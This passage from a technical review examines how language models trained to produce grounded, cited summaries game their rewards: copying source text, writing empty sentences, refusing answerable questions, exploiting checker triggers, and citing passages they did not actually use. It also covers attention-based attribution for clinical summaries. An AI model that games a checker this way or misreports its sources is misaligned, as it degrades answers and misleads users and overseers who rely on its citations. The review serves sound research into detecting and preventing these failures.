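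Nobody had trained a model to copy in that test. Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *Copying Is Not Grounding*, found that models learn to do it when the reward is the share of sentences that the source supports. They call a sentence *copied* if at least half of its words fall within exact matches of five or more words with the source, and *authored* otherwise. Let ρ be the share of copied sentences, and let $s_c$ and $s_a$ be the shares of copied and authored sentences that the checker accepts. The reward is then

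$$R = \rho s_c + (1-\rho)s_a = s_a + \rho(s_c - s_a)$$

If the checker accepts copied sentences more often than authored ones, the reward rises with every sentence that the model copies instead of writing.

In an invented example, a model produces 20 sentences, and its reward is the share that the checker accepts. The checker accepts every copied sentence and 75% of those the model writes itself. If the model copies four sentences and writes 16, the checker accepts 4 + 12 = 16, and the reward is 80%. If it copies 16 and writes four, the checker accepts 16 + 3 = 19, and the reward is 95%. The model's own writing is no more reliable, because one in four of the sentences it writes itself is still unsupported.

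Real models show a similar gap. When Qwen3.5-9B, an open model, answered ASQA questions, the checker rejected 15.3% of its authored sentences and 4.2% of its copied ones. Human annotators compared the model outputs in the RAGTruth collection with their sources and marked errors in 12.2% of authored sentences and 1.9% of copied ones, so the gap does not come only from the checker.

Pham and colleagues then trained Qwen3.5-9B in several ways to raise the share of supported sentences. They told the models not to write citation marks, and the checker compared each sentence with all the passages, so the experiment tests a reward for support, not for choosing the right citation. A reward for citation recall can also encourage copying, because a copied sentence is easy to cite correctly.

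| Training | Supported sentences | Expected answers found | Words per answer | Words copied | Refusals | Empty sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.1% | 45.5% | 73.5 | 38.8% | 6.1% | 21.5% |
| GRPO | 98.9% | 27.6% | 13.7 | 72.8% | 0.0% | 18.1% |
| GRPO with a drift penalty | 92.3% | 41.8% | 60.0 | 39.2% | 14.7% | 28.5% |
| GRPO with drift and copy penalties | 92.0% | 20.2% | 36.9 | 11.8% | 64.5% | 67.4% |
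| Direct preference optimization | 94.6% | 41.8% | 55.7 | 53.4% | 1.7% | 16.9% |

With plain GRPO, the reward came close to its maximum while the answers shrank to about 14 words, most of them copied. Llama-3.1-8B instead often wrote "empty sentences", such as "A film was made" or, in reply to a question about a song, "A song was released". Empty sentences are supported sentences that the model wrote itself rather than copied, and that the checker would also accept from the question alone. The checker accepted 99.8% of Llama-3.1-8B's sentences, but the model's answers contained only 0.5% of the expected content.

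Copying is sometimes appropriate. GopherCite has to copy its quotations, and a reader who wants exact wording may prefer copied text. But a summary has to condense its source, and a reward for support alone does not train a model to do that.

### One score for every token

GRPO makes the problem worse because it gives every token in an answer the same update weight, called the advantage. For answer *i* in a group,

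$$A^{(i)} = \frac{R(y^{(i)}) - \mu}{\sigma}$$

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. Its sign decides whether all of the answer's tokens become more or less likely.

Pham and colleagues give an example with two answers of three sentences each. In the first, the source supports all three sentences, but one is copied. In the second, the source supports two sentences that the model wrote itself, but not the third. The reward is the fraction of sentences supported, so the answers receive 1 and 2/3, which gives advantages of +1 and −1. Training therefore makes the copied sentence more likely and the two supported sentences in the second answer less likely. Deleting the unsupported sentence would raise the second answer's reward to 1, so the model also learns to write less.

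The same thing happened in a large sample of answers from the untrained models. Among the sentences whose probability GRPO would change, it would make 72.0% of the copied ones more likely, compared with 75.5% of the original ones that had real content and support, and 58.8% of the empty ones. The training signal therefore hardly distinguishes a copied sentence from a good original one.

Scoring sentences separately, as Huang and colleagues do, removes this problem but not the incentive to copy. Pham and colleagues tested a reward of this kind, which still gave full credit to each copied sentence. Models trained with it copied more than the untrained models did in all 20 combinations of model and dataset.

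### Why a copy penalty is not enough

The obvious remedy is to subtract something for copying:

$$R' = R - \lambda c$$

Here *c* is the share of copied words. Pham and colleagues set λ to the difference between $s_c$ and $s_a$ in each model's answers, so that a copied sentence would earn no more than an authored one. For Qwen3.5-9B, λ was 0.071.

Copying fell, but the model learned to earn the reward without writing anything useful, by saying that the passages didn't contain the answer. A refusal like this copies nothing, and the checker usually accepts it. On ELI5, the model refused to answer 95.4% of the questions, yet a separate checker still counted 1.1 supported sentences per answer, so it was accepting the refusals too. Across all the models and datasets, the passages at least partly answered 47.2% of the refused questions.

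The usual penalty for drifting too far from the original model also failed. It held copying at the original level, but refusals more than doubled and the answers became shorter and less informative. Pham and colleagues argue that a stronger penalty would shrink the improvement along with the shortcut, because the reward would still favour the same behaviour.

### Authored-Sentence Credit

Pham and colleagues' own method, Authored-Sentence Credit (ASC), rewards only sentences that the model writes itself. A sentence *s* earns credit if it passes three tests: it isn't copied, the question alone doesn't support it, and the passages do. With *g* for the checker's probability of support, *q* for the question and *P* for the passages, the credit is

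$$r_s = \mathbf{1}[c(s) < 0.5] \times \mathbf{1}[g(s,q) < 0.5] \times \phi(g(s,P))$$

$$\phi(p) = \max\left(0,\; 1 - \frac{\ln p}{\ln 0.5}\right)$$

Each bracketed test equals 1 if the sentence passes and 0 if it fails. The function φ gives more credit for higher checker confidence. The credit is 0 at a probability of 0.5, about 0.26 at 0.6, and about 0.85 at 0.9.

ASC then compares each sentence with all the sentences in the group of answers, instead of comparing whole answers:

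$$a_s = \frac{r_s - \mu}{\sigma}$$

The mean and standard deviation are now calculated over the sentences' credits. In the two-answer example, suppose the four good sentences earn full credit, while the copied sentence and the unsupported one earn none. The mean is 2/3 and the standard deviation is about 0.47, so each good sentence has an advantage of +0.71 and each of the other two has −1.41. Training therefore makes the good sentences more likely in both answers. A copied, empty or unsupported sentence always ranks last, so training never makes it more likely.

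The researchers trained four models, Qwen3.5 with nine and four billion parameters, Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.2-3B, on 3,689 questions from ASQA and RAGTruth. They tested them on those two datasets and on three that they had kept out of training, ClapNQ, ELI5 and ExpertQA. These are the averages over all five datasets for Qwen3.5-9B:

| Training | Unsupported share of authored sentences | Supported authored sentences per answer | Words copied | Words per answer | Refusals |
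|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.7% | 2.17 | 28.1% | 97 | 4.9% |
| Share of supported sentences | 3.9% | 2.03 | 27.2% | 83 | 23.3% |
| The same with a copy penalty | 0.9% | 1.22 | 6.2% | 29 | 79.7% |
| Sentence-by-sentence support | 3.1% | 2.16 | 30.9% | 92 | 11.8% |
| ASC | 2.9% | 3.04 | 22.2% | 109 | 0.2% |

All four trained versions used the drift penalty. Over the 20 combinations of model and dataset, ASC cut the unsupported share of authored sentences by a median of 38% and raised the number of supported ones by a median of 46%. With the other three models, the sentence-by-sentence reward had a lower average error rate than ASC, but the models trained with it copied more and wrote fewer supported sentences of their own.

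Gemma-4-31B, a language model that had no part in the training, judged the errors. People found a smaller improvement than Gemma did. In a blind comparison of 250 pairs of sentences from Llama-3.1-8B's answers to ELI5 questions, they marked 33.2% as unsupported before training and 24.8% after ASC, a relative drop of 25%. Gemma found a drop of 38% for the same model and dataset.

Removing parts of ASC brought the problems back. Without the copy test, the share of copied words in Qwen3.5-9B's answers rose from 22.2% to 33.3%, above the untrained model's 28.1%. Without the test for empty sentences, the error rate on ExpertQA rose from 3.7% to 7.5%.

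### Are the answers better as a whole?

Pham and colleagues also had two language models, Gemma and Mistral-Small-3.2-24B, compare whole answers and choose the one that would serve a reader better. They instructed the judges not to favour quotation or length. Ties count as half a win, and a score of 50% means the trained model's answers were as good as the untrained model's.

| Training | Supported sentences | Wins against the untrained model, Gemma | Wins against the untrained model, Mistral | Key points covered |
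|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.5% | Not applicable | Not applicable | 45.0% |
| Share of supported sentences | 92.7% | 43.6% | 43.4% | 42.0% |
| The same with a copy penalty | 90.2% | 34.8% | 30.8% | 31.4% |
| Sentence-by-sentence support | 92.2% | 49.5% | 48.0% | 45.1% |
| ASC | 90.6% | 51.0% | 49.1% | 46.8% |

Every method raised the share of supported sentences, but none produced answers that both judges preferred to the untrained model's. ASC was level with the untrained model. The sentence-by-sentence reward was close behind, and ASC won only about 51% of direct comparisons with it. Two people compared 75 pairs of answers from ASC and the untrained model. They preferred ASC's answer 22 times and the untrained model's 12 times, with ties in the rest, a difference that could be due to chance.

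ASC is weak when the source has no answer, because a correct refusal earns no reward and the model learns to answer anyway. On questions that the untrained model had rightly declined, ASC's answers beat the refusals in only 32.3% of 181 comparisons judged by Gemma. The copy test matches only exact words, so it counts a close paraphrase as original writing. Even so, ASC produced fewer near-copies than the untrained model in 17 of the 20 combinations.

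An ordinary summarizer would need a different test for empty sentences, since it has no question to compare them with. The copy threshold might also need to change, because some wording in a good summary, such as names, dates and legal terms, has to match the source.

### When the checker is wrong

Even a perfect checker would not prevent copying, because the source does support a copied sentence. Checkers also make mistakes, and a model trained against one can learn to exploit them.

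Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies of faulty checkers in reinforcement learning, mostly on mathematics and computer code. Let $\rho^+$ be the share of bad outputs that a checker accepts and $\rho^-$ the share of good outputs that it rejects. If the errors are random, the average reward is

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{reward}] = \rho^+ + (1 - \rho^+ - \rho^-)\,r^*$$

where $r^*$ is 1 for a good output and 0 for a bad one. Suppose a checker accepts 10% of unsupported sentences and rejects 20% of supported ones. A supported sentence then earns 0.8 on average and an unsupported one 0.1. The difference is 0.7 instead of 1, so the model learns more slowly but in the right direction.

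In coding experiments, *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) reports a peak test score of 0.892 when both error rates were 5%, 0.869 when both were 30%, and 0.781 when both were 50%, at which point the reward carries no information about quality. These figures come mostly from single training runs, but they suggest that a model can tolerate many random errors.

The harm from a checker's errors depends less on how often they occur than on whether the model can find a reliable way to trigger them. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment with arithmetic problems in which the checker accepted any answer containing the word "python". Only 0.6% of the model's answers were correct, compared with 85.6% in normal training. When a trigger worked only half the time, the model did not learn to use it.

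A support checker could have such triggers. For example, a checker that accepts true statements even when the source doesn't contain them would reward a summarizer for adding facts from memory. ASC offers little protection against this, because the summarizer earns the most credit when the checker makes a confident mistake.

A checker's instructions can also encourage copying. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) describes a citation reward in which a language model acts as the checker and rates how well a source supports each statement. Its instructions define full support partly as the statement and the source text being "almost identical". A model trained on this reward has a direct incentive to copy, even if the checker follows its instructions perfectly.

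Training with two checkers of similar overall accuracy can also produce different citation habits. Leung, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?*, compared eight language models as judges of citations. Judges with similar F1 scores differed in how often they accepted bad citations and rejected good ones. One test case paired the claim that the Taylor series is a finite sum with a citation to a textbook page that defines it as an infinite sum. A lenient judge might accept the citation because the page covers the right subject, and a model trained on that judge's scores could learn to cite pages that are on topic but don't support the claim. Leung and colleagues did not train a model, so this effect remains a prediction.

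The errors are hard to see when the same checker is used for both training and scoring. Aly and colleagues trained a simplified version of CaLF with each of four checkers and scored every result with ALCE's checker. Training with ALCE's own checker gave the highest citation F1, 81.9, even though it ranked third of the four on a separate benchmark. Training with the top-ranked checker gave 77.7. At least four points of the higher score therefore probably came from learning the scoring checker's biases, and RSAT's 3.7-fold gain could be inflated in the same way.

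## Attention-based checks of clinical summaries without extra training

CaLF, RSAT and Authored-Sentence Credit all retrain the model that writes the text, so that model can learn the support checker's mistakes. *Cite-While-You-Generate* (Yan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) leaves the model unchanged and uses its attention weights to cite a source for each sentence of a clinical summary. A revised version, retitled *From Attribution to Abstention*, names the system ClinTrace and adds a score for flagging or withholding doubtful sentences.

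*MultAttnAttrib* (2026) treats methods like ClinTrace, which recover sources from a model's own computations, as a separate family from citation training and citations added afterwards. Sethi, Miller and colleagues (2025), in *Loyola at ArchEHR-QA 2025*, had already used attention to pick evidence from clinical notes when answering patients' questions. Their best method combined attention with clustering.

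### From attention weights to a citation

A language model has many layers, each with several attention heads. When the model predicts a token, each head spreads a total weight of 1 over the earlier tokens, including those of the source. The first version of the method turns these weights into citations in four steps:

1. **Split the source.** A program divides the source into numbered sentences.
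2. **Average the weights.** For each new token *t*, it averages the weight on source token *i* over all *L* layers and *H* heads:

$$\bar{a}_t(i) = \frac{1}{LH}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\sum_{h=1}^{H} A_t^{(\ell,h)}(i)$$

3. **Vote.** It takes the *k* source tokens with the highest averages and assigns the new token to the source sentence that contains most of them. Call that sentence $\hat{s}(t)$.
4. **Cite.** Summary sentence *j*, with tokens $T_j$, cites source sentence *i* if enough of its tokens were assigned there:

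$$\frac{1}{|T_j|}\sum_{t \in T_j}\mathbf{1}[\hat{s}(t) = i] \ge \tau$$

For the model Qwen2.5-VL-7B, *k* is 3 and τ is 0.16. For LLaVA-NeXT-7B, they are 5 and 0.12.

One of the published summaries begins "The patient reports weight gain and infertility." This sentence has eight tokens if each word and the full stop count as one. Suppose two of the top three source tokens for "infertility" are in statement 4 of the dialogue and one is in statement 3. The program then assigns "infertility" to statement 4. If it also assigns "and" to statement 4, the first five words to statement 1 and the full stop to statement 2, then statement 1 has 62.5% of the tokens, statement 4 has 25% and statement 2 has 12.5%. With τ at 0.16, the sentence cites statements 1 and 4 but not statement 2, whose share is too small. These assignments are invented, but Yan and colleagues say the sentence paraphrases statements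 1 and 4.

Citation F1 fell from about 76 to below 13 when the researchers replaced the vote by assigning each token to the sentence containing its single most attended source token. The result was the same for every τ they tried, which suggests that nearly all the tokens were assigned to the same source sentence, regardless of the summary's content.

The citation rule is also flawed because an invented claim will almost always receive a citation. Every token counts as a vote for some source sentence, so the shares add up to 1. With τ at 0.16, a summary sentence can go without a citation only if its votes are spread over at least seven source sentences.

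For a dialogue that includes a photograph, the method either measures attention to the image directly or replaces the image with a one-sentence caption written by the model. With direct attention, it assigns the image to the summary sentence with the most attention to it, so exactly one sentence cites the image, even if several or none depend on it.

### How accurate the citations are

Yan and colleagues tested the first version on 363 doctor–patient dialogues, 263 of them with an image, and on 156 chest X-ray reports from the MIMIC-CXR collection. In the X-ray task, the model summarizes a radiologist's findings as a short impression. They compared the attention method with two others that also need no extra training. One cites the source sentences whose embeddings, or learned representations, are most similar to the summary sentence's. The other prompts the model that wrote the summary to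 cite its own sources.

The table covers the 256 cases without images. An exact match means a summary sentence cites every source sentence in the reference answer and no others.

| Model | Method | Citation F1 | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Attention | 76.3 | 58.7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Embedding similarity | 72.1 | 41.7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Asking the model | 40.1 | 27.8% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | Attention | 62.3 | 23.3% |
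| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | Embedding similarity | 63.9 | 13.5% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | Asking the model | 42.6 | 23.5% |

Attention was clearly best with Qwen. With LLaVA-NeXT, embedding similarity had a higher F1 and asking the model gave slightly more exact matches, although Yan and colleagues write that attention "still leads". They chose *k* and τ for Qwen on the same cases they used for the final scores, which usually inflates results. However, they also chose the best threshold for the embedding method, and attention's lead with Qwen holds for any τ from 0.10 to 0.26.

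On the cases with images, Qwen's citations matched the reference exactly, for both text and image, in 34.9% of sentences with captions and 26.5% with direct attention. The figure for embedding similarity was 8.5%. The results for LLaVA-NeXT contain an error, because with direct attention they list both text and image as correct in 18.1% of sentences but the text as correct in only 13.3%.

To produce the reference answers, a GPT model received the source and the summary and chose supporting sentences by "semantic similarity and information content". The scores therefore measure agreement with another model about which text supports a claim, not whether Qwen relied on that text. The study didn't include a model trained to cite, so the results don't show whether attention could replace citation training.

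### A groundedness score for each sentence

ClinTrace also uses attention to score how well the source grounds each summary sentence. If $\phi_j$ is the average groundedness score for sentence *j*, the rule for flagging is

$$\text{flag sentence } j \text{ if } \phi_j < \phi_{\min}$$

Yan and colleagues don't give a number for $\phi_{\min}$. They tested ClinTrace with Qwen3-8B and the medical model HuatuoGPT-7B, and used Claude Opus 4.6 to judge whether the source supported each sentence fully, partly or not at all.

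In 2022, PINOCCHIO used attention only to help decide which words to allow. ClinTrace gives the reader a source for each sentence and a warning if the sentence's score is low. But it scores what the model has already written, so it can flag or withhold a sentence but, unlike PINOCCHIO, can't steer the model to different words.

The paper includes four summaries by Qwen3-8B with their scores:

| Summary | Sentence, shortened | φ | Judge's verdict |
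|---|---|---|---|
| Skin condition | Patient reports weight gain and infertility | 0.027 | Supported |
| | Doctor notes a mole and warts | 0.023 | Partly |
| | Diagnosis, with a link to insulin resistance | 0.020 | Partly |
| | Polycystic ovary syndrome may explain the infertility | 0.016 | Unsupported |
| Diabetes insipidus | Patient has a cough and is worried about exams | 0.025 | Supported |
| | Appetite, swallowing and urination symptoms confirmed | 0.023 | Partly |
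| | Doctor looks at the eye and makes the diagnosis | 0.018 | Partly |
| | Cough is probably a secondary symptom | 0.015 | Unsupported |
| X-ray with a port | "IMPRESSION:" | 0.034 | Unsupported |
| | Port is correctly positioned | 0.035 | Supported |
| | Heart size and chest contours are normal | 0.023 | Supported |
| | Both lungs are clear, with low volumes | 0.021 | Partly |
| X-ray with a central line | "IMPRESSION:" | 0.035 | Unsupported |
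| | Line ends in the correct vein | 0.033 | Supported |
| | Pleural effusions are stable or smaller | 0.022 | Partly |
| | Heart and chest structures are unchanged | 0.022 | Supported |

The score flags the two most serious errors. Nobody in the first dialogue mentioned polycystic ovary syndrome, and Yan and colleagues point out that a doctor who believed the summary might order unnecessary hormone tests. The second summary calls the cough secondary, which might lead a doctor to overlook a separate lung problem.

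Partly supported sentences are harder to catch. Excluding the two headings, a cutoff of 0.020 would flag both invented explanations and one of the six partly supported sentences, with no false alarms. Catching all six would require a cutoff just above 0.023, which would also flag two of the six fully supported sentences. The researchers chose these examples as illustrations, so we can't estimate a reliable error rate from them, but they show the tradeoff a hospital would face.

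Flagging the last sentence of every summary is a much simpler rule that does almost as well on the same examples. It would catch both invented explanations and one partly supported sentence, with one false alarm. Yan and colleagues note that the scores tend to fall as a summary goes on, and suggest that attention becomes diluted as the text grows. These summaries also begin with facts from the source and tend to end with interpretation, where errors are more likely. A fair test of φ would compare sentences at the same position in different summaries.

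A high score can also come from attention to text that isn't clinical evidence. The heading "IMPRESSION:" makes no medical claim, yet it has one of the two highest scores in each X-ray summary. Yan and colleagues attribute this to strong attention to the prompt's instructions.

*CARE* (2026) describes a more systematic way to choose a cutoff for medical summaries, using documents whose errors are already labelled. Its scores come from a language model judge instead of attention. On 46 documents, the cutoffs flagged 81% to 100% of the sentences that clinicians had marked as hallucinated, depending on the dataset and the clinician. However, 29 of those documents were also used to set the cutoffs. A hospital could calibrate $\phi_{\min}$ in the same way, but it would need its own labelled summaries.

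### Are attribution, groundedness and support one signal?

Yan and colleagues report that correctly attributed pieces of text score higher on groundedness and are more often supported. They conclude that the three measures are "views of the same underlying signal". The correlation makes φ useful for deciding which sentences to check first, but it doesn't establish their conclusion.

Part of the correlation may come from how the measures work. If the judge finds no source for a sentence, the correct attribution is an empty list. The voting rule almost never returns an empty list, so it would get nearly all such sentences wrong. Attribution errors and unsupported claims would then occur together even if attention contained no information about support.

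The correlation could also arise because some sentences are easier to summarize than others. When a summary repeats "Right PICC line ends at low SVC" almost word for word, the model's attention is probably concentrated on the source sentence, the source is easy to identify and the claim is hard to get wrong. When a summary sentence combines several findings, attention is probably more spread out, the sources are harder to identify and mistakes are more likely. To separate these effects, the researchers would need to compare sentences with similar positions, lengths and amounts of copying.

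The summary's sentence about pleural effusions misreports the findings even though the model attended to the relevant source sentences. In the source, the fluid around the right lung has decreased and the fluid around the left is unchanged. The summary merges these into "stable or decreased", which loses the difference between the two sides. According to Yan and colleagues, the model's attention was split between the two source sentences. They suggest that this split explains the summary sentence's moderate score of 0.022, but the next sentence in the summary has the same score and is fully supported.

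A later study with the same first author tested more directly what attention measures. Yan, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *OmniTrace*, added up the attention that each answer gave to each source, using the last third of the model's layers:

$$M(c, u) = \sum_{i \in u}\;\sum_{t \in c}\;\bar{a}_t(i)$$

Here *c* is a sentence of the answer, *u* is a source and $\bar{a}_t(i)$ is the average attention from token *t* to position *i*. OmniTrace cites a source only if its score is at least 1.5 times the average for the other sources of the same type. If attention is spread evenly, OmniTrace cites nothing, unlike the voting rule, which always finds a source.

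The researchers then hid the two highest-scoring of 15 passages and images and measured how much less probable the original answer became. With Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, the log-probability per token fell by 0.42, compared with 0.08 when they hid two sources at random. Attention therefore identified material that the model relied on. With MiniCPM-o 4.5, the difference was much smaller, at 0.27 compared with 0.16.

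Attention to a sentence's sources also correlated with how much the sentence depended on them, at 0.60 for documents and audio and 0.26 for video. But low attention identified wrong answers for only one model, and only on audio questions. Yan, Guo and colleagues conclude that the strength of attention shows whether a sentence draws on its sources but "is not a general detector of wrong answers". A wrong answer is not quite the same as an unsupported sentence, but the result is evidence against treating reliance on sources and correctness as the same thing.

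### Not every attention head is useful

The difference between models is a problem for any method that simply averages attention. In *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025) found that some attention heads focus on the relevant words while others focus on apparently unrelated text. Averaging over all heads, as Yan and colleagues do in step 2, worked poorly for the model Phi-3.5-mini.

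Their remedy, AT2, learns a weight $\theta_{\ell h}$ for each head. If $\text{Attn}_{\ell h}(s)$ is the attention that a head gives to source *s*, averaged over the tokens of the output, the score for that source is

$$\text{score}(s) = \sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\theta_{\ell h}\,\text{Attn}_{\ell h}(s)$$

To learn the weights, the researchers took 2,000 examples, removed random parts of each input 32 times, and measured how each removal changed the output's probability. This takes about 64,000 runs of the model but is done only once. In tests that included news summarization, AT2 then matched methods that repeat such removals for every new output. The same approach also helped OmniTrace with MiniCPM-o 4.5. On documents, it raised the effect of the sources OmniTrace identified from 23% to 96% of the effect of those found by hiding each source in turn.

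AT2 leaves the summarizer unchanged, but it requires training. A developer who wants to avoid all training has to test whether plain averaging works for the chosen model.

### Memory, and access to the model

The model calculates attention anyway, so reading it requires no second model or extra run. But according to Hugging Face's *Attention backends*, the basic way of computing attention keeps the full table of weights in memory, which slows the model down. Faster methods rearrange the calculation to avoid storing that table. The first version of Yan and colleagues' system uses the basic method.

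Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, for example, has 28 layers with 28 heads each. For an input of 4,000 tokens, the full set of attention weights contains 28 × 28 × 4,000², or about 12.5 billion numbers. At two bytes each, they take up about 25 gigabytes, more than the model itself.

OmniTrace avoids most of this overhead by running the model with fast attention and recalculating only the weights for the token being generated, which doesn't change the output. Cohen-Wang and colleagues also recalculated the weights afterwards, and their whole method took less than half as long as running the model over the text once.

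All these methods need the model's internal values, so the user must run the model or use a provider that supplies them. A user who accesses a closed model through a company's interface normally receives only the text. The company could run the check, but a hospital using its service could not.

The hospital could feed the finished summary through an open model and read that model's attention. This might help find relevant passages, but it would show what the open model attended to, not what the closed model used. The hospital could still test whether the closed model relied on a detail by changing that detail in the source, as with the date in the bridge notice.

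## What each approach explains, and to whom

An approach can help one person and be useless to others who need a different explanation. A doctor who reads a summary of a patient's record may want to check a claim before acting on it. An engineer who maintains the summarizer may want to know why the program blocked or allowed a word. If the summary leads to harm, an investigator will want to know which text, if any, led the model to make the claim.

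| Approach | Reader checking a claim | Engineer tracing a blocked word | Investigator tracing a cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained citations | A source to look up | Little, except where a rule controls quotation | A lead, but the model may not have used the cited text |
| Rule-based checks, as in PINOCCHIO | No link to the source | A record of the checks that the word passed or failed | Why the program accepted the word, but not why the model proposed it |
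| Training-data filters | No link to the source | A list of deleted examples and their scores | Nothing about an individual claim |

ClinTrace is also rule-based, but it does give readers a source. Comparing models trained with and without a data filter shows the filter's average effect, but not what caused a particular bad headline.

A citation from a trained model helps the reader most, but it doesn't come with a reason for the choice of source. Schreieder and colleagues list this missing explanation as an open problem and argue that users should be able to see why a model chose one source over the other candidates.

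### Citations found after the fact

A model can write a claim from memory, such as the closing date of Alder Bridge, and then cite a passage that happens to agree. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, call this post-rationalization. A support checker can't detect it, because the passage does support the claim.

Wallat and colleagues call a citation faithful only if the model received the document, the document supports the statement, and the document had a causal effect on the statement. Adding irrelevant text therefore should not change the citation if the answer stays the same. They tested this with Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that the company Cohere trained to give cited answers.

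The model answered questions from Natural Questions using five Wikipedia passages. The researchers then copied a short cited phrase from the answer, such as "Emperor penguin", to the end of a different passage and ran the model again. A bare phrase doesn't support a claim, so if the model cited the altered passage, that suggests it was only matching words.

| Passage that received the phrase | Test cases | Model cited it for the phrase |
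|---|---|---|
| A random passage | 1,344 | 12% |
| A passage the model had judged relevant but not cited | 702 | 57% |
| A passage the model had cited for something else | 829 | 55% |

The new answer repeated the original phrase in 63% to 70% of cases, and the percentages in the last column appear to cover only those cases.

The paper's abstract reports that up to 57% of citations lack faithfulness. That figure is the rate at which the model cited passages that the researchers had altered to attract a citation, not the rate in ordinary use. The test also doesn't show that the answers came from memory, because Command R+ might have taken "Emperor penguin" from the right passage and then cited the wrong one. Either way, its citation would be an unreliable record of where the claim came from.

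Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test on a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B. As a control, they subtracted the rate at which the model cited the same passage without the planted words. In one case, the model correctly named Heath Ledger as the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited the article about Ledger. They then added "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but cited that summary, although the article about Ledger was still in its input.

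When Khan and Bhuyan planted words in passages that the model had retrieved but not cited, the citation moved for 14.0% of claims on Natural Questions, 14.8% and 9.1% on two other sets of questions based on Wikipedia, and 2.9% on a set based on web text. These rates are much lower than 57%, partly because the researchers counted every claim, including those whose wording changed in the second answer.

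The control made the most difference for passages that the model had already cited for another sentence. When the researchers counted a citation anywhere in the answer, the model cited 79% to 90% of these passages with the planted words and 100% without them, because the researchers had selected passages that already had a citation. Wallat and colleagues' 55% concerns the same kind of passage, but they describe counting only citations for the copied phrase, so the selection may not have inflated their figure.

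Khan and Bhuyan also tested three search agents that other researchers had trained from Qwen2.5-7B with rewards for correct answers. None was clearly more faithful than the original model, and one had a slightly higher rate of post-rationalization on all four sets of questions. The experiment could reliably detect only differences of about seven percentage points or more. It also doesn't cover systems like CaLF, whose training selects for good citations as well as correct answers.

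*How Do LLMs Cite?* examines the internal process that produces a citation. *Cited but Unused* (Abbas, Zia and Windridge, 2026) reports that research on one eight-billion-parameter model found that the model chose citations by shallow cues, in a process that ran in parallel with writing the answer.

GopherCite writes a claim first, then a quotation to support it. Menick and colleagues describe a supporting quotation as a kind of explanation, but write that their method "makes no attempt to guarantee" that the quotation gives the model's real reason for the claim.

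### Changing the source

Abbas and colleagues ran the test from the bridge example on a larger scale. They took a value from the answer, usually a date, replaced it with a false one everywhere it appeared in the retrieved passages, and asked the question again. If the model repeated the original value, it had answered from memory.

This test covered 800 ASQA questions for each of six models, with inconclusive cases excluded. In the Qwen2.5 family, the share of answers from memory rose from 1.2% for the smallest model (0.5 billion parameters) to 13.3% for the largest (14 billion). For Llama-3.1-8B it was 15.7%.

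The rate also depends on how far the false date is from the true one. For the largest Qwen model, it was 8.5% when the date was two to five years off, 13.3% at 18 to 40 years and 17.6% at 120 to 200 years. A model may follow a plausible passage but fall back on memory when the passage looks wrong, so no single figure measures how often it relies on memory in normal use.

In about a quarter of its records, the largest Qwen model gave the changed date from the passages, added the date it recalled, and wrote that the source seemed wrong. Abbas and colleagues counted these answers as based on the passages. Such an answer is more useful to an investigator than one with only a citation, because it shows both the source's claim and the model's disagreement.

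Most answers from memory still had citations. In the four models with three billion parameters or more, 89% to 100% did, about the same as for answers from the passages. Checking whether a claim has a citation is therefore almost no help in determining whether the model took it from the passages or from memory.

Abbas and colleagues also found that a support checker could not separate the two kinds of answer. When it read the cited passage, it scored 0.532 for Qwen2.5-7B, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A good checker should have rejected the 35 answers from memory, because the researchers had removed the original date from every passage and none of these answers cited a passage containing the date it gave. Abbas and colleagues explain the low score by saying that a model answering from memory chooses a passage that agrees with it. That doesn't explain this result, though it is a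 good argument about ordinary use, where even a perfect checker would approve such a citation.

### Deleting the evidence

An investigator can also delete text from the source and measure how much less likely the model is to make the claim. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) uses this method to find the text that led a model to make a statement, whether or not the text supports it. If a model misread passage B of the bridge notice and wrote that the council had £2 billion, no passage would support the claim. ContextCite should still identify passage B, which would show the investigator how the error arose.

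For a claim *r*, a source *C* and a piece of evidence *E*, the fall in log-probability is

$$\text{drop} = \log p(r \mid C) - \log p(r \mid C \setminus E)$$

where $C \setminus E$ is the source without the evidence. Deleting one sentence at a time is slow for a long document. ContextCite instead deletes random sets of sentences, measures the claim's probability each time, and fits a linear formula that predicts the probability from the sentences that remain. Each sentence's weight in the formula is its score. The fitting method favours formulas with few non-zero weights, because a claim usually depends on only a few sentences. In one example, 32 runs were enough for a source with 98 sentences.

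On news summaries and two sets of questions, ContextCite's scores matched or beat those based on attention, gradients or similarity of meaning. It can also expose tampering. When researchers planted malicious instructions in a source, it ranked the planted text as the most influential more than 95% of the time.

Chuang, Cohen-Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SelfCite*, add a second test. They keep only the cited text and check whether the claim remains probable:

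$$\text{hold} = \log p(r \mid E) - \log p(r \mid C)$$

The reward is the sum of the two scores, in which the probability given the full source cancels out:

$$\text{reward} = \log p(r \mid E) - \log p(r \mid C \setminus E)$$

Suppose a model writes that Alder Bridge closed to lorries on 3 March. With invented probabilities and natural logarithms, the scores might be:

| Case | Full notice | Without cited passage | Only cited passage | Drop | Hold | Reward |
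|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cites A and depends on it | 0.60 | 0.03 | 0.54 | 3.0 | −0.1 | 2.9 |
| Cites B by mistake | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.03 | 0.0 | −3.0 | −3.0 |
| Cites A but also knows the date from training | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.2 | −0.1 | 0.1 |

In the last case, the citation supports the claim but gets almost no reward, because the model could have written the sentence without passage A. The citation would also get almost no reward if another passage repeated the date, even if the model had taken the date from passage A.

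### Reliance as a training reward

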